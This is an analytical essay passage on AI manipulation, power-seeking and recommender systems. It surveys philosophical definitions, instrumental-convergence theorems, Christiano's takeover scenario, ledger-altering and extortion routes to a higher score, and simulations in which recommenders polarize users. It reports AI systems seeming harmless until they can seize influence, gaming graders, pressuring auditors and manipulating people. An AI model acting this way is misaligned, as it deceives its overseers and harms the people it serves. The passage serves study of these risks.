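Korsgaard also explains more directly what is wrong with lying. A liar works out which levers to pull to get the desired result, and so "treats someone's reason as a tool". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) collects similar views. Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators use people's ability to respond to reasons for their own ends, rather than bypassing it. The painted crack is a good example because the trick depends on the customer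 reasoning sensibly from a false belief about the frame.

This approach handles flattery better than the tests of consent do. Low gears are a reason to buy a bicycle in a hilly town, whereas a compliment about the customer's build, even if she sees through it and enjoys it, has no bearing on whether the bicycle is any good. But the approach has trouble with the threat, because the threatened customer reasons well. Buying the bicycle may really be the best way to get her old one back. We need something like Korsgaard's requirement of power to explain why the shopkeeper wrongs her.

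Respect for reasoning can also be too demanding if it rules out appeals to emotion. Graphic pictures of smokers' lungs, for example, don't seem obviously manipulative, even though they may tell people nothing new. The philosopher Sarah Buss goes further and argues that manipulation usually leaves people able to choose, and that much of it is benign, as in courtship. Her opponents can answer that false beliefs make a person less able to achieve her own ends, even if she made every choice herself.

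### What counts as manipulation

Most philosophical definitions treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a version of the first view, defining manipulation as influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition covers subliminal advertising but not nagging, which is hard to miss. On trickery accounts, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a false belief, an unsuitable emotion or a misplaced focus of attention. Nagging and emotional blackmail needn't involve any of these. Pressure accounts cover both but leave out tricks that don't pressure anyone. Some philosophers therefore count either trickery or pressure as manipulation, and others doubt that any definition can cover every case.

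Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe four features that a definition for AI might use:

- **Incentives:** influencing people raises the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective.
- **Covertness:** people don't know how the system is trying to change them.
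- **Harm:** people end up worse off than they would have been without the influence.

Each feature raises problems. If a definition of manipulation leaves out intent, a system that did something manipulative once while trying out actions at random would count as a manipulator. If it leaves out harm, a program that chooses maths exercises to change what students believe about maths might count too. But to measure harm, researchers have to say what would have happened without the system, and it isn't clear what a social media feed without a recommender would be.

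In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by the methods each uses. Rationally persuasive outputs give people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative outputs exploit cognitive biases or misrepresent information in ways likely to degrade people's decision-making. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, since a fitness coach may cite good medical evidence and shame a client about their body in the same session.

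The definitions differ on messages that are true but selective. Carroll and colleagues mention someone who keeps a traveller off a plane by telling her about real recent crashes. Suppose a railway's booking assistant, which is rewarded for every ticket it sells, tells a nervous customer about real recent plane crashes but leaves out how rare they are.

| Definition | Is the crash message manipulation? |
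|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Unclear: she knows the railway wants to sell tickets, but may not notice what is missing |
| Trickery | Yes: her fear is out of proportion to the danger |
| Pressure | No: the assistant imposes no cost on her if she flies |
| El-Sayed and colleagues | Partly: the facts are relevant, but the choice of facts exploits a bias towards vivid examples |
| Carroll and colleagues' four features | The incentive is present; the other three depend on details |

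Even supporters of the trickery account could disagree about this case. Some say manipulators must themselves regard the belief or emotion as faulty. On that version, someone who sincerely thought flying was dangerous could send the message without manipulating anyone. Others say the belief or emotion only has to be faulty in fact. The second version is easier to apply to AI, because we can check crash statistics more easily than we can find out what a program believes.

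A message can also harm people without being manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who follows good advice to serve a child a nutritious meal, not knowing the child is allergic to an ingredient.

### Systems without intentions

Kleingeld describes a woman at a music festival who sits down in the dark on what she thinks is a large bag but is actually a man who has drunk himself into a coma. On Kleingeld's account, she isn't using him as a means, because she reasons only about a bag. By the same logic, a program that doesn't reason about customers can't use them as means, even if its false deadlines fool thousands of them.

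The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation considers how to judge an algorithm that finds such tricks by trial and error, as the program that writes marketing emails does. We could say that manipulation doesn't require intent, that the algorithm manipulates only in a looser sense, or that the manipulation traces back to designers who took too little care to prevent it.

Carroll and colleagues define intent without taking a position on whether a system has a mind. Some current models probably have intent in this sense, since the versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied changed their behaviour to suit what they believed about the grader. But Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for their systems' safety, however unpredictable the systems become.

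O'Neill's account of intention supports this. She writes that Kantian ethics can assess only intentional acts, but that it extends to corporations and governments because they have decision-making procedures. She also argues that people intend the normal and predictable results of what they do. A couple who use no contraception can't credibly say they never meant to have children. Similarly, a company can't credibly say it never meant to mislead anyone if it rewards a program for sales, knows that false deadlines increase sales, and does nothing to stop the program from using them.

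A careful company has a better excuse if its program finds a trick that nobody foresaw. It probably hasn't used its customers merely as means, though it may still owe them refunds. It loses that excuse if it learns about the trick and leaves the program running.

### Questions for judging a design

Designers can judge a system without settling on one definition of manipulation or deciding whether the system has a mind.

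One way to test whether misleading people raises the system's score is to add the missing facts to a successful message and see whether it still works. If the railway's assistant sells far fewer tickets once it mentions how rare crashes are, the score probably rewarded the omission.

To find out whether people would accept an influence if they saw it, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking them. Facebook, for example, could ask its users how much time they would like to spend there next month. Designers could also ask afterwards whether users approve of how they have changed, but this is weaker evidence, because the influence may have produced the approval. Designers can't avoid influencing people altogether, since every menu has to list something first, but that doesn't justify every influence. Similarly, a passenger on a crowded subway can't avoid bumping into people, but he still shouldn't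 deliberately bump a rival out of the door to make him miss a job interview.

**Can people refuse?** A subscription that takes one click to start and a long phone call to cancel makes refusing hard. Someone desperate also finds it hard to refuse a sale, and O'Neill says such a sale can be coercive even if it looks like an ordinary purchase. She admits that it is hard to say where normal bargaining, which often includes some threat, becomes coercion.

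People who are free to refuse an offer may still be treated merely as a means. In one philosophical example, a rich man offers to pay for a poor mother's children to attend excellent schools if she becomes his personal slave. She understands the offer and is free to decline it, yet many people think he would be treating her merely as a means. Designers should therefore also ask what happens to people who refuse. A customer who can go to another bicycle shop is in a much better position to refuse than one who would have to go without insulin.

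## What changes as the optimizer gains power

A dishonest shopkeeper can do only limited harm, because he can't write the consumer laws, edit his bank balance or manage without customers. A much more capable system with the same objective of making money might be able to do all three. Its need for customers is one of the main things that might stop it from harming them, so their safety depends a lot on how long that need lasts.

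### Why different goals lead to the same means

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and power. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone counteracts them. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot that only plays chess. The robot can't play if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to resist. More energy and matter would help it play more, and its goal gives it no reason to care who gets hurt when it takes them. It also has a reason to protect its goal, since it would win fewer chess games if it came to prefer checkers.

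In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued more carefully that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because those things would raise their chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Few people feel an urge to fill out a tax return, but most file one because trouble with the tax office would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

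One of the exceptions Bostrom described involves reputation. An agent that nobody trusts misses out on good deals, so it might make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify the change. Its dependence on other people would then make it more honest.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent is in a world with a finite number of states. Each state has a reward, and the agent's actions determine, possibly with some randomness, which state comes next. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward. They asked which actions are optimal for most ways of assigning rewards to states.

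Suppose a robot stands at a fork. Going left switches it off for good, and going right lets it settle permanently in any one of three rooms. The off state and the three rooms each have a different reward, and we consider every way of assigning the four rewards. If the robot's goal is to maximize its long-run average reward, it should go left only when the off state has the largest reward, which is true in a quarter of the assignments. With 99 rooms, it is true in one out of 100.

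Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, with only the states relabelled, then at least as many shuffles favour the first action as favour the second. The result requires some further conditions, such as that the agent can't reach the same states in another way. They defined power as how well an agent could do from its current position, averaged over a range of possible rewards. With rewards drawn evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has power 1/2, and one with a free choice between two states can have power 2/3. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, so for most rewards the best long-run policy avoids dying straight away, even if the rewards are unrelated to the game's usual score.

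The theorems cover optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, and Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. Their paper also gives an example of a world in which seeking power is a detour for most rewards. It conjectures, but does not prove, that agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. And we can't learn which rewards designers will actually choose by counting shuffles of a reward function.

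Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers more general decision trees and any ranking of final outcomes. He concludes that the claim that power is a convergent goal has some truth but may not predict much. Often we can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a law degree and a medical degree each qualify people for jobs that the other doesn't. Tarsney finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would presumably serve almost every goal better than any other option.

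### When the means becomes the end

In these arguments, money is useful because it buys something else. A paperclip maximizer with a million dollars would spend it on wire. But if designers make money the objective, we don't need a theorem to predict that the system will seek it. Tarsney's problem of ranking options also becomes easier, because we know the agent's objective. Power and survival are still only means for such a system, so the arguments about them apply to it as to any other.

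People who want money for a purpose can have enough of it. Someone saving for a house can stop after buying one, and even a paperclip maximizer would have no use for money once it ran its own mines and factories. A system that maximizes money always gains from another dollar, unless its designers cap the score. The votes in a single election are limited, but a system with 90% of them could still pursue the last 10%. If its score adds up votes over many elections, it also has a reason to hold more elections.

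Other goals also stop limiting the pursuit of money. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that money would help with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A system that valued only money would have no such reason to hold back, and would avoid robbing banks only if robbery were unprofitable.

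### Six ways to raise the score

Such a system could gain money, votes or reputation in at least six ways. In the table, a claim keeps its worth if its holder can still use it to get people to do things.

| Route | Example | Does the claim keep its worth? | Does the score reveal a problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better service | Making a warmer coat | Yes | There is none to reveal |
| Persuasion | Inventing a deadline | Yes, though a reputation may collapse if people find out | Only if people find out and leave |
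| Coercion | Threatening to delete a customer's files | Money does, and votes do while officials honour the result; forced praise earns no real reputation | Only if people resist |
| Changing the rules | Lobbying for a ban on rival coats | Usually, while people accept the new rules | No |
| Altering the ledger | Adding zeros to a balance | Only while others honour the false entry | No |
| Replacing people | Creating artificial buyers, voters or followers | Only if the replacements, or people they fool, will do something for the holder | No |

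Extorted money buys as much as earned money, so a claim that keeps its value is no evidence that anyone received a service in return. Reputation is harder to extort, because a restaurant that threatens its guests into leaving five stars still can't make them believe the food is good. But if the objective is the average rating, the threats still raise the score.

Changing the rules often works better than breaking them, because courts and police defend gains made under the new rules. A company that gets its rivals banned keeps all of its revenue legally. A party that redraws the voting districts can win more seats with the same votes, and officials will still obey the winners. But if an election is obviously rigged, people may stop treating its result as a reason to obey anyone.

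In his talk, Omohundro illustrated altering the ledger with a hypothetical chess robot that contains a counter of games won. If its goal is to make the counter as large as possible, it can increase the counter and stop playing. He compared this to rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centres and refused food. His remedy was to define the goal as what the designers want to happen in the world. That works in principle for chess, since the robot either won a game or didn't. It is harder for money because a bank balance is itself a ledger entry, not a record of some physical stock. Designers would have to specify money that people will continue to honour, and no database contains that quantity.

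The effect also depends on whose ledger the system alters. If it edits only its own copy of the balance, it gains no money it can spend, and the bank may never notice. Editing the bank's records in effect counterfeits money, which the system can spend until somebody checks. Even after a system had set its score to the maximum, anyone who could correct the entry would threaten that score. Auditors and engineers would then be on a causal path from the system's decisions to its score, so it could have a control incentive on them.

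The simplest way to replace people is to have two programs trade with each other. If the programs run shops that sell the same coat back and forth a thousand times for $100, the shops record $100,000 of revenue between them. This trick would satisfy an objective of revenue but not one of profit, because neither shop is any richer. Followers are easy to fake if a platform counts accounts instead of people. Votes are harder to fake, because the law ties each ballot to a person, so the system would have to forge registrations or get the law changed.

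Some artificial buyers are genuine. A program that controls a power station and wants to buy steel can pay with money that is as good as anyone's, because a dollar carries no record of whether a person paid it. The money would still be a claim on cooperation, but machines would provide the cooperation.

In the effort-split model, a seller that got better at everything by the same factor kept dividing its effort the same way. The later routes in the table don't fit that pattern, because trying to break into a bank usually earns nothing until it succeeds. Service is also limited because people want only so many coats, while a number in a database can grow very large. A more capable seller could therefore switch suddenly from service to something else. But banks and election offices will have better AI too, and if their defences improve faster than the attacks, the switch might never happen.

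### Christiano's scenario

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes how measurable goals could go wrong across a whole society. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But trial and error won't help Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because there is no quick way to measure that. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't.

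Profit is supposed to measure what companies do for consumers. In Christiano's scenario, pursuing it eventually "mostly means manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft". These correspond closely to persuasion, changing the rules and coercion in the table. Police forces in the scenario similarly reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their failures. Investors lose out too, because when they try to use their profits to change the world, their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Christiano gives wealth on paper as an example of an easily measured goal and contrasts it with effective control over resources.

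At first, people notice the abuses, improve the measures and ban the worst tactics. But as the economy gets more complicated, human reasoning can't keep up, so people have to automate the corrections, and the automated systems also optimize for something easy to measure. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really do get richer for a while.

The second half of Christiano's post is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves. He uses "influence" to mean control in general, including control of an army, not just effects on people's minds. A system that wants influence has a reason to perform well on almost any training objective, because performing well gets it more influence. Early on, it would make itself useful and look harmless. After a war or a serious cyberattack, people might be unable to recover if many automated systems failed at once.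 Influence-seeking systems would then gain more by preparing for what comes afterwards than by continuing to behave well.

In the comments, Christiano wrote that his median outcome was instead that people solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also thought that most plausible ways for an AI to corrupt its sensors would leave early hints that a weaker AI could spot, though this protection would eventually fail. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, doubted that the slow decline would last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the manipulation, while people who had already lost the power to do that would go on to lose nearly all control.

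The first half of the scenario depends on manipulation improving faster than people's ability to detect and punish it. Christiano's post gives reasons to expect this but no measurements of either. His claim that profit will *mostly* mean manipulation and theft is much stronger than the claim that a profit-seeking system will sometimes use them.

### A ruler who wants gold

People who are less worried can point out that even a completely selfish maximizer may need a thriving society. The blogger Mencius Moldbug invented an alien called Fnargl, who comes to Earth to rule for a thousand years and then leave with as much gold as possible. He cares about people roughly as much as people care about bacteria. Nothing can hurt him, and he can kill anyone by snapping his fingers, but he has no other powers and can't walk.

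Fnargl would do better to let people run a normal economy and tax it in gold than to send everyone to the gold mines. Miners need food and dig faster with machines, so some people have to farm and others have to build the machines. He would want fair courts, because people who are feuding produce less, and predictable taxes, because people plan better when they know what they will owe. He could also leave the press alone, since it can't hurt him.

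The story shows that a ruler who wants one useless thing can have reasons to provide many useful ones. Similarly, people in sport and mathematics pursue goals with no direct practical value and develop useful skills and tools along the way. A single, simple goal also helps a large organization act consistently, which is one reason companies that aim at profit can be so productive.

Even in the story, Fnargl's interests only partly match people's. He has no reason to care for someone who can never work again, unless neglecting them would make the workers less productive. As the thousand years run out, he has less and less reason to leave anything behind. He also depends on people for information, and they have reasons to lie to him about how much gold there is.

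The argument stops working if the ruler no longer needs human help. A superintelligent Fnargl could mine the gold with its own machines, and people would then compete with it for land and energy. It would have a reason to limit what they could do, unlike the original Fnargl, which had a reason to make them productive.

### Trade under law

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that law could make peaceful trade the better choice for most AI systems, even ones that don't share human goals. He imagines a paperclip maximizer with roughly human abilities. If it stole or used violence, people might imprison it or switch it off, and it would then make no paperclips. If the law let it own property and sign contracts, it could take a job and buy paperclips with its wages, and it would have less reason to hide its goals.

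Barnett cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that rational parties don't go to war merely because they want different things. War harms both sides, so there is usually a deal that both would prefer, and they fight when they fail to reach it. A takeover also needs a plan that could leak, and every additional ally makes a leak more likely. AI systems that expect newer models to overtake them might even support a rule against robbing the weak, since it would protect them once they were weak themselves.

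A commenter on Barnett's post replied that the same reasoning extends beyond property rights. Being able to own property helps an AI get more paperclips, but it might get still more if it could also secretly start a pandemic, since AIs don't get sick. In the commenter's example, an AI could double its wealth this way, with a 40% chance of getting caught. If it would lose everything when caught, the gamble leaves it with 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 times its present wealth on average. An agent that maximizes expected money would take the gamble, though one that is averse to risk might not. Negotiation doesn't solve the problem, because a deal in which people pay the AI not to start a pandemic is extortion, and the AI can ask for more five minutes later.

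Barnett accepts that his argument doesn't cover every agent, such as one whose final goal is to steal. His example also assumes an agent with roughly human abilities, which the police have a good chance of catching. Within that limit the argument is strong. It may be even stronger for a system that seeks money than for one that seeks paperclips, because a bank balance, unlike paperclips, wouldn't survive the collapse of the courts and the banks. A system that wants its money to keep its value therefore has a reason to protect the institutions that honour it, though a system that only wants the number in its account to go up does not.

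### Doubts about the argument from power-seeking

Thorstad's objection is to the way people use instrumental convergence to argue that AI will permanently disempower humanity. He separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would probably pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

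The argument for catastrophe needs the last claim, but its defenders often give reasons only for the first. Most people sometimes pursue money, few rob banks, and very few try to rule the world. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose draft *Instrumental Convergence?* studies agents with randomly chosen desires, also doubts that convergence supports predictions of dangerous power-seeking. As Thorstad describes Gallow's work, an agent that got rid of human control might even have fewer options, because it could have fewer others to interact with.

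Thorstad then challenges the theorem about keeping options open. The first objection is that the theorem is mainly about avoiding shutdown. That could explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to take over, but not why the AI would try.

His most inventive objection replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might count sheep forever. Suppose that in the fork example Dreamland has 100 states to settle in, and there are still three rooms on the right. Dreamland then contains the largest reward in about 97% of shuffles (100 of every 103). If counting shuffles predicts behaviour, we could make most agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. But the number of states is a poor guide to what a clever agent will do if it would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same.

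Thorstad also denies that an agent could easily have had shuffled goals. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he came close to becoming one. His upbringing made him care about other people, and training might do the same for an AI. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused and explained why.

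These objections seriously weaken the inference from "almost any goal" to catastrophe. They are less reassuring about a system whose designers reward it for making money. Thorstad replies to the shuffling argument that training shapes goals, but here training would shape them towards money. A language model might retain other values from its earlier training that could restrain it. But what a model says in conversation is weak evidence about what it does for reward, as the broken promises in Højmark and colleagues' experiment suggest.

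### When machines can do people's work

People are useful to a money-seeking system because they work for it, pay it and accept its money. Machines could replace them in each of these roles, perhaps at very different times.

Suppose a worker produces goods worth 100 a day and uses food, land and energy worth 40. A ruler like Fnargl gains 60 by keeping the worker. A machine that does the same work on 10 would bring in 90. The ruler can keep both and gain 150, so the worker is still useful. This is similar to the principle of comparative advantage, which says that trade can benefit both sides even if one of them is better at everything. But if land and energy are scarce, the 40 that supports the worker could instead run four machines that bring in 360. So people might still be able to do useful work but not earn enough to live on.

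People who have lost their wages can still be customers if they own shares, have savings or receive a pension. As long as the law protects that property, companies will compete to sell them things. This arrangement could be comfortable and might last a long time. However, a system can't profit by giving people money to spend on its own products, so it has no reason to keep them as customers once their money runs out. Companies run by machines could still increase their revenue by selling steel, electricity and computer chips to each other.

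The people who honour money include judges, bank staff and police officers, and they can refuse. If machines took over these jobs as well, a bank balance might work exactly as before, with no person able to stop honouring it. Christiano imagines military leaders who give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. Owning property wouldn't protect people much then, because property rights also depend on someone to enforce them.

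Votes might keep a system dependent on people for longer. If only citizens can vote and the count is honest, a vote-seeking system needs citizens even when machines do all the work, but it needs them only for their ballots. Fnargl had a reason to want people to be healthy, skilled and able to rely on the courts, because such people produce more gold. A vote-seeking system may do just as well with poor, badly informed people, provided they vote the right way. It might take great care to keep them alive while controlling almost everything they hear.

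## Clicks and watch time: recommender systems

Recommender systems are programs that pick items for each user, such as the posts in a social media feed or the next video on YouTube. They already choose much of what people read and watch. Their usual objective is engagement, meaning clicks, likes, watch time and other reactions that a platform can count. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten types of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a post for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

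A recommender system shows an item, the user reacts, and the reaction becomes the reward that shapes what the system shows next. (Language models that learn from users' likes are in a similar loop.) The user changes too. Someone who watches a few videos about astronomy might get interested in it or get sick of it, so what she clicks on next month depends partly on what the system shows her today.

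### The next click and long-run engagement

Suppose a user clicks on 50% of the cooking videos she sees and 30% of the political ones. Each political video she sees raises her chance of clicking on the next one by five percentage points, up to 75%, and her interest in cooking never changes.

A system that maximizes the chance of the next click will always show her cooking, because 50% is more than 30%. Over 30 videos, it gets 15 clicks on average. A system that maximizes total clicks over the same 30 videos will show her only politics. This loses half a click over the first four videos, but by the tenth video she clicks 75% of the time, and the total is about 20. If the system had only five videos to show, cooking would get more clicks.

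In reinforcement learning, designers usually set how far ahead a system looks with a discount factor, γ, which is a number between 0 and 1. The system maximizes

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward from the next recommendation, r₁ the reward from the one after that, and so on. If γ is 0, only the next click counts. If γ is 0.999, a click 30 steps later counts for about 97% as much as an immediate one.

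Only the long-run system in this example gets a reward for making the user more political. The next-click system could also change her, for instance by showing her so many cooking videos that she becomes a keen cook. That change would be a side effect, because the score for each recommendation doesn't include her later clicks. In a causal influence diagram, a path runs from the recommendation through her later interests to the score only if the score includes what she does later.

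The same calculation would reward the system for getting her interested in astronomy, so the change needn't be bad. Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for when a system's behaviour changes the data it later receives. One of their examples is a collision alarm whose crash predictions turn out wrong because it makes drivers brake. In contrast, if a news site full of inflammatory articles drives moderate readers away, its recommender becomes more accurate because the remaining readers are easier to predict.

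Real platforms don't divide neatly into the two kinds. Milli and colleagues note that platforms run experiments to see which ranking algorithms keep users coming back. Even if each algorithm only predicts the next click, this selection could favour one that happens to change users in a profitable way, much as population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that another learner would benefit from any change it caused. This mostly worked in their simplest tests but didn't work well in their simulated news recommender.

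### User tampering in simulation

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied how a recommender that learns to maximize long-term reward behaves when it can change its users. They define user tampering as a recommender increasing its reward by changing its users' interests instead of matching them.

A recommender can't observe interests directly. In one example, Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she cares about politics and Bob because his friends are in the photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a separate node for interests, on a path from recommendations to later clicks. With interests on that path, a recommender can have an instrumental control incentive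 on them.

Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender acts on this incentive, or "exploits user tampering", if it makes at least one recommendation that it would not have learned to make from the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences.

Their simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user. Each time, it picks an article from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and it gets a reward of 1 for a click. The five users start with these probabilities of clicking:

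| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

When a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies that user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that is above 1 on average. The probability can't go above 0.75. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way, and centrists don't change. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research finding that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarized.

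The recommender learns by Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward from each action in each situation and updates the estimates with experience. A situation consists of how many articles the user has seen from each source and how many of them the user clicked on. The discount factor is 0.999. Kasirzadeh and Evans used the simple form of Q-learning, instead of the neural-network version that is more practical for large platforms, because the simple form has been proved to converge towards the best policy.

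With left-wing users, the trained recommender mostly shows left-wing and centrist articles in the first quarter of the session, which reveals what kind of user it has. In the second quarter it mainly shows right-wing articles, although these users click on only one in ten of them. In the second half it switches to left-wing articles, which they are now more likely to click on. It does the reverse with right-wing users and mostly shows centrists what they already like. A strong-left user who started by clicking on 40% of left-wing articles could end up clicking on as many as 75%.

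The wasted recommendations eventually gain more clicks than they lose if they come early enough. Suppose that one right-wing article raises the strong-left user's probability of clicking a left-wing article by a tenth, from 0.40 to 0.44. Showing the right-wing article loses 0.3 of a click at first, and the recommender makes up the loss after eight left-wing articles.

The recommender learned essentially the same policy each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it, and it used the policy on new users whom it hadn't met in training. Yet a much cruder recommender earned similar rewards by choosing at random for the first third of the session and then sticking to whichever source had done best so far. So the learner polarized its users for little gain, which is worrying, but it also suggests that a designer could have avoided most of the tampering without losing many clicks. (Designers might also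 penalize changes in preferences, or reward clicks that a frozen model of the user predicts.)

The result depends heavily on the rule about opposing articles. The simulation gave the recommender only one way to change people, and its users couldn't leave. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) used more complicated simulated users. Each has a political belief between −1 (far left) and 1 (far right). Articles fairly close to a user's belief pull the belief towards them, and very distant ones push it away. Users who click a lot become easier to influence, and users who keep getting articles they don't want may leave.

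Sparr also looked at what a recommender's owner could make it do on purpose, rather than what it might learn by accident. He trained three recommenders with a neural-network version of Q-learning. One was rewarded for any click, one only for clicks on far-left or far-right articles, and one only for clicks on moderate articles. He then tested them on 1,000 simulated users, along with a random recommender and a hand-written rule that finds each user's favourite category and keeps recommending it.

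| Recommender | Share of recommendations clicked | Share of users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 100% |
| Hand-written rule | 61% | 20% |
| Rewarded for any click | 60% | 15% |
| Rewarded for extreme clicks | 59% | 18% |
| Rewarded for moderate clicks | 51% | 23% |

The recommender rewarded for extreme clicks moved users to the two ends of the scale, though about half of the centrists left before it could move them. It first showed mildly slanted articles to people who leaned slightly to one side, then showed them extreme ones once they were clicking regularly. The recommender rewarded for moderate clicks pulled people towards the middle, so the same technique can also reduce polarization.

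In this simulation, the polarizing recommender lost only one percentage point of clicks compared with the one rewarded for any click, and the share of its users who left was only three points higher. Sparr regards these losses as a strong argument against deploying such systems, but an owner who wanted to polarize the simulated public could have done so with little loss of clicks or users.

The recommender that was rewarded for any click gathered people into two clusters, around −0.5 and 0.25. Fewer people ended up with extreme views, but people's views were further apart on average. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender was also rewarded for any click, but it polarized its users. The results probably differ because the researchers made different assumptions about how people react to articles.

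These experiments come from papers published between 2020 and 2023, and none of them involved real users. They show that a learner can discover and use a way of changing people if one exists, but not whether real people change in that way.

### Amplifying what people already click on

Critics of real platforms often merge three claims: that feeds amplify what users already click on, that feeds harm users in the users' own judgment, and that feeds change what users want. The evidence is clearest for amplification.

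Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, ran a field experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. Users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which shows the latest posts from accounts they follow. The average post in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed also contained 58% fewer posts from news organizations and 27% more from political activists. People who switched to it became more engaged with X, by 0.14 standard deviations. (A standard deviation, or SD, measures how much people or posts typically differ from the average.)

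In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets from the engagement-ranked feed of each of 806 Twitter users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. They then asked the users about each tweet. The engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger than the most recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD. For political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Both feeds depend on whom a user follows, so the users' choice of accounts can't fully explain these differences.

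But amplification doesn't always make what people see more extreme. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) chose 125 people, most of whom watched far-right videos, from a panel of 87,988 and programmed bots to copy their viewing histories. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos. One bot then kept copying the person for another 60, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations, for example by always taking the top video in the sidebar.

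On average, the bots that followed the recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people did. The difference was small for people who watched centrist news, with an effect size below 0.2, and larger for heavy viewers of far-right videos. In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, and far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage.

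This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations weren't pushing people toward extreme videos in 2021 and 2022. But a bot has no opinions, so the method can't detect whether the videos would have changed a person's opinions. The real people may also have picked up some of their tastes from earlier recommendations, including those from before YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

### Harm by people's own account

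People can click on things they would rather not see. Milli and colleagues asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it. Users rated engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall (by 0.06 SD) but rated engagement-ranked political tweets lower (by 0.18 SD). The engagement-ranked tweets also made readers angrier (by 0.27 SD) and happier (by 0.12 SD).

Ranking by what users say they want isn't an obvious solution. When Milli and colleagues built each user's feed from the ten tweets that user had rated highest, it was happier and less hostile. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from fewer attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. They had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, so a platform with millions might do better.

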